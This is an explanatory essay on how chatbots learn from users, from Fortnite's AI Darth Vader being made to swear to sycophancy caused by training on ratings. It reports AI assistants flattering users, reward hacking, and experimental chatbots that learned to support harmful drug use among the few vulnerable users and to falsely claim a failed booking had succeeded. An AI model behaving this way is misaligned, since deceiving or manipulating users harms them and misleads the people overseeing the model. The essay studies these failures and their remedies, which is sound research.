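Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear almost at once. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* describes how the streamer Loserfruit put a swear word in a question about food. Vader repeated the question, including the swear word, and then told her, "Such vulgarity does not become you". GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports that Epic told Kotaku it had released a fix within 30 minutes.

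Vader had picked up the word from her, but only for that conversation. A language model chooses its next words based on the conversation so far, so a word the player has just used becomes more likely. But the conversation doesn't change the numbers inside the model, so a player who starts a new conversation meets the same Vader as before. *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader*, a repost of a press report, quotes Epic's promise to "not use any of your interactions with Darth Vader to train AI models".

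Vader and Tay both repeated what a user had just said, but Epic had not built a function for repeating users, and had tried to prevent bad language with instructions and filters. An Epic representative told Game File (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*) that if a player keeps trying to make Vader break the rules, he leaves the team and the player cannot recruit him again in that session. This protects other players from hearing the result, but it doesn't teach the model anything.

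### Why deleting user data is not enough

As in the Forza cases, the makers of Tay and Luda tested them on groups much smaller than the public that later used them, and a hostile minority could spoil them for everyone else. Companies and newspapers were quick to blame that minority, but Jeon Chang-bae, the chairman of a Korean AI ethics association, told the Korea Times that Scatter Lab was fundamentally responsible because it had released Luda before it was ready. Turn 10 could likewise have blamed players for teaching Drivatars to ram, but the studio decided to record those players and put the result in other people's races.

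Removing player data, the remedy Turn 10 eventually chose, would do less for a chatbot. It will stop a Drivatar from ramming if the Drivatar rams only because it copied a player, although the cause of the ramming is disputed. A modern language model's general training text already contains insults, slurs and threats, so Vader could still swear if everything Fortnite players said to him were deleted. Removing abuse from the general text as well would be a much larger job. It might also make the model worse at recognising abuse, since the classifier in SafetyMix struggled with subtle insults when its training data included no correctly labelled ones.

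Companies can instead restrict what a chatbot can say, but this makes its replies less varied. LIGHT's characters could use only lines that the researchers had checked, and the researchers did not let players talk to the models that composed their own sentences. Scatter Lab, by contrast, replaced Luda's stock of private messages with newly composed sentences. This reduced the risk of repeating someone's private chat, but the company then had to watch for new offensive sentences.

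Palumbo reports in *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* that Epic has since let creators build their own talking characters in Fortnite. If one of these characters insults a player, the words may come from the creator's instructions, the conversation or the model's original training. A tester could check whether the character has learned from players by asking it the same polite question in many new conversations before and after an update. If the insults became more frequent, the tester would still have to check whether the company had trained the character on players' conversations or had only changed its instructions or the underlying model.

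## Assistants trained to win their users' approval

Tay and Luda took their words from people. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also learn from people's opinions of their answers, which makes them more like the creature in Black & White, which learned from its player's strokes and slaps. Researchers most often blame this training for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. As with ramming by Drivatars, it is disputed how much of this behaviour was learned from users.

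### How ratings train an assistant

A player's stroke changes the creature directly, but an assistant can write too many different answers for people to rate them all, so its developers train a second model to predict the ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers see several answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to write high-scoring answers more often.

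A company can also train a reward model on its users' ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. If a share p of users approve of an answer, its score might be:

score = ln(p / (1 − p))

An answer that 50% of users approve of scores 0, and one that 60% approve of scores 0.41. Suppose a user is wrong about something. Before this training, the assistant corrects such mistakes 80% of the time and flatters the user by agreeing 20% of the time. Half of users approve of the correction and 60% approve of the flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for how ideal training would change the two shares:

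new share ∝ old share × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and ∝ means we then scale the shares to add up to 100%.

| Strength of training (β) | Flattering answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% |

With strong training, an assistant almost never gives a correct answer that half the users liked if another answer's approval was ten points higher. The reward model accurately predicted what users would approve of, but nobody asked them whether they would rather know the truth.

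The result also depends on how often the assistant flattered users before training. If it had done so in only one of every 1,000 answers, the strongest training in the table would raise that to about 5%. The creature has the same limit, since a player can't reward it for eating a villager until it eats one.

Correct answers can get higher ratings than flattering ones even when most raters prefer the flattery in most cases. Suppose people compare a flattering answer with a correct one in ten cases, and 55% prefer the flattery in nine of them. In the tenth, the flattery is so excessive that only 5% prefer it. Using the same formula, with p as the share who prefer the flattery, the nine cases add up to 1.8 points in its favour and the tenth counts 2.9 points against it, so the correct answers score higher on average.

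Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. The researchers then had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreement had scored higher, the selected answer repeated the user's mistake more often when there were more answers to choose from. On the other questions, the same procedure made the assistant less sycophantic.

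### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

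In its second, more specific account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it now believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how two signals are weighted can reverse which answer training rewards. Suppose the main signal scores the correct answer 0.3 points above the flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.41 points higher. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the correct answer leads by 0.21 to 0.12. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer leads by 0.21 to 0.15.

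OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. Before the release, the company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures such as their ratings. In the example above, the flattering answer would have got 60% approval in such a trial and the correct one 50%, so the flattery would have looked like an improvement. The results of OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

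OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial for volunteers and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's account deserves some trust because the company had every record it needed and was admitting an embarrassing mistake. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Like Turn 10 in 2023, OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs signal.

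A live experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) isolates the effect of such a signal better. It randomly assigned users to one of three versions of an assistant and counted how often they left a "Love" reaction on its messages. Two of the versions used a reward model that predicted these reactions, one giving it moderate weight and the other heavy weight. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the heavy one, most of all in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavy version also showed visible reward hacking, meaning that it used tricks to raise its score. Users' reactions can therefore change an assistant's personality considerably, though the experiment did not measure false or harmful agreement.

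### Targeting the users who could be manipulated

An assistant that flatters everybody is fairly easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an assistant could learn to treat only some of its users badly. They started with a small language model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

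In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, it was supporting them. In another set, the tool the chatbot used to book a ticket failed, but the user could see only what the chatbot wrote. Users rated it badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

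Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward this. They described these users to the chatbot as gullible or dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% in their drug habits and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It still learned to single out the 2% when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

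Even a few users can be enough for an assistant to learn to treat them differently, because doing so raises its total reward. Suppose 100 users each give +1 or −1. Two of them like encouragement and dislike sound advice, and the other 98 feel the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, while encouraging everyone earns −96. Giving sound advice to the 98 and encouragement to the two earns 100. If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, training pushes it towards the last policy, even though that earns only four points more than giving everyone sound advice.

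Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into training, but even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead began to discourage people from taking the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter didn't flag this as harmful. GT Sophy found similar loopholes in Sony's rules about who had caused a collision.

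Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often showed little difference between the harmful chatbots and the original one. In the therapy experiment, they showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the test scores of a chatbot that still gave harmful advice, so a developer who trusted the scores would have thought the problem was solved.

No real person took part in these experiments, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's assistant has learned it. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the assistant usually knows nothing about them. Ordinary users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

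### How sycophantic assistants were in 2026

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or has given too little reason to agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing, and noted for each one whether agreement would be justified. Across the 14 models they tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

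They then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, as an assistant with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was and not just to extra text. This matters for OpenAI, which planned more personalisation after the GPT-4o episode. Letting people choose an assistant's tone differs from giving it their profile, but the profile may need its own safeguards.

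For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic randomly sampled a million of users' conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, it agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

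Both studies suggest that assistants are less likely to correct people who resist correction. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. In the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the average model agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

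The two sets of figures can't be compared directly, because one comes from messages written to provoke sycophancy and the other from ordinary use. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. The paper warns that researchers usually rely on automatic judges that nobody has checked against people's own perception of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their automatic judge, which agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. Anthropic checked a small subset of its classifier's decisions by hand.

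### Whether assistants learned it from ratings

If ratings taught assistants to flatter, people comparing answers should prefer the flattering ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of such comparisons and found only a weak preference. In the collection with the strongest preference, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right.

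The collections differed most when users made false claims about moral or personal matters. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while paid raters in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company's choice of raters can therefore decide whether its assistant learns to flatter users on such matters.

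*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the ratings explanation. It reports tests of three small models whose makers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates examples of good answers, and only then learns from preferences. Before preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it had afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

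Even the earliest versions sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time on a test of opinions where 50% would be neutral. These models had mostly learned their sycophancy by imitation, so they resemble a Drivatar more than a creature trained by stroking.

The small models may still have learned some of their sycophancy from ratings indirectly. Many of their examples of good answers were written by larger models that had been through preference training. If raters had taught a large model to flatter, a small one could learn the habit by copying its answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace this, because the makers of the large models do not publish their training data. Their results also don't rule out users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o. An earlier version of that model was less sycophantic, and the change came after an update that gave users' ratings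 more influence.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Bad training in one area can affect a language model's behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot that had learned from user feedback to mislead people in one kind of conversation often behaved worse in others too. Training a model to have a good trait can also cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

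A creature in Black & White would be less likely to generalise in this way. It built a separate decision tree for each desire, so a lesson about which villagers to eat stayed in the tree for food. A language model uses the same parameters for every subject, so changing them to improve how it talks to lonely people may also change how it answers medical questions.

Training an assistant to be less sycophantic on one subject may also make it less sycophantic on others. Anthropic trained Claude on artificial conversations about relationships, based on how users had pushed it into agreeing, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationships, and it also improved on other kinds of personal guidance. However, Anthropic changed other things between the two models and doesn't claim that this training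 caused the improvement.

### Feedback that removes flattery

These results support the argument that training on feedback can also remove the faults it causes. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI scored a new model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A later update, which drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

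The reply is right about the method, but in these cases the effective feedback came from the company's own standards and from experts, not from whether users liked the answer. Users helped test the new models. Anthropic used conversations that people had sent in with the feedback button and in which an older Claude had been sycophantic. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer is useful for finding where the assistant goes wrong, even though it is a bad reward.

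Automatic graders can also reward agreement if their instructions are careless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, then asked a language model to write marking instructions for each, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for "social harmony" favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They used each set of instructions to train one small model, and trained another to do the opposite. The models trained with the instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, modestly more than the 36.9% for those trained to do the opposite.

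A company can overcorrect, as Sony did with its first collision penalties for GT Sophy. In 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in its model Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement only when the user is wrong, and only enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. The main difficulty is detecting mistaken agreement reliably. In the example with 60% and 50% approval, the right deduction would be 0.41 points, which keeps flattery at its original 20%.

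### One owner or millions of users

The closest resemblance between an assistant and the creature is that both learn from what people reward, whether or not those people would endorse the lesson. The player who fed a hungry creature and stroked it didn't mean to teach it to eat when tired. A traveller who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation doesn't want to be lied to either, but both people rewarded what they could see. Both learners can also adapt to a particular person. The creature kept a record of its player's personality to please them, and the chatbot in the therapy experiment picked out the few users it could please by harming them.

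The comparison is weaker when it comes to intention. A player strokes the creature to teach it, can watch what it eats next, and can slap it to correct it. A user who clicks a thumbs-up may only mean "thanks". They see one conversation out of millions, and can't tell what the assistant learned from the click or correct it.

One person can teach such an assistant very little, whereas twenty strokes were enough to make eating villagers a settled habit in the earlier example. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had each rated one answer, a single rating would have been one in five million. Flattery can therefore come from users' ratings without any one user teaching it. A user who always rewards honesty may still get a flattering assistant, much as a Drivatar may ram players who did not train it.

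This moves much of the responsibility to OpenAI. Only the company could see all the ratings together, and it decided how much they should count. OpenAI accepted this, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

Shapira and colleagues suspect that letting people rate answers to their own questions makes an assistant more sycophantic, because somebody who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They have not tested this, but a company could by showing the same answers to the people who asked and to strangers, then training one assistant on each set of ratings. Suppose both groups gave the correct answer 50% approval, but the people who asked gave the flattering one 60% and strangers gave it 45%. With the strongest training in the table, the share of flattering answers would rise from 20% to 94% under the askers' ratings,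 but fall to about 3% under the strangers'.
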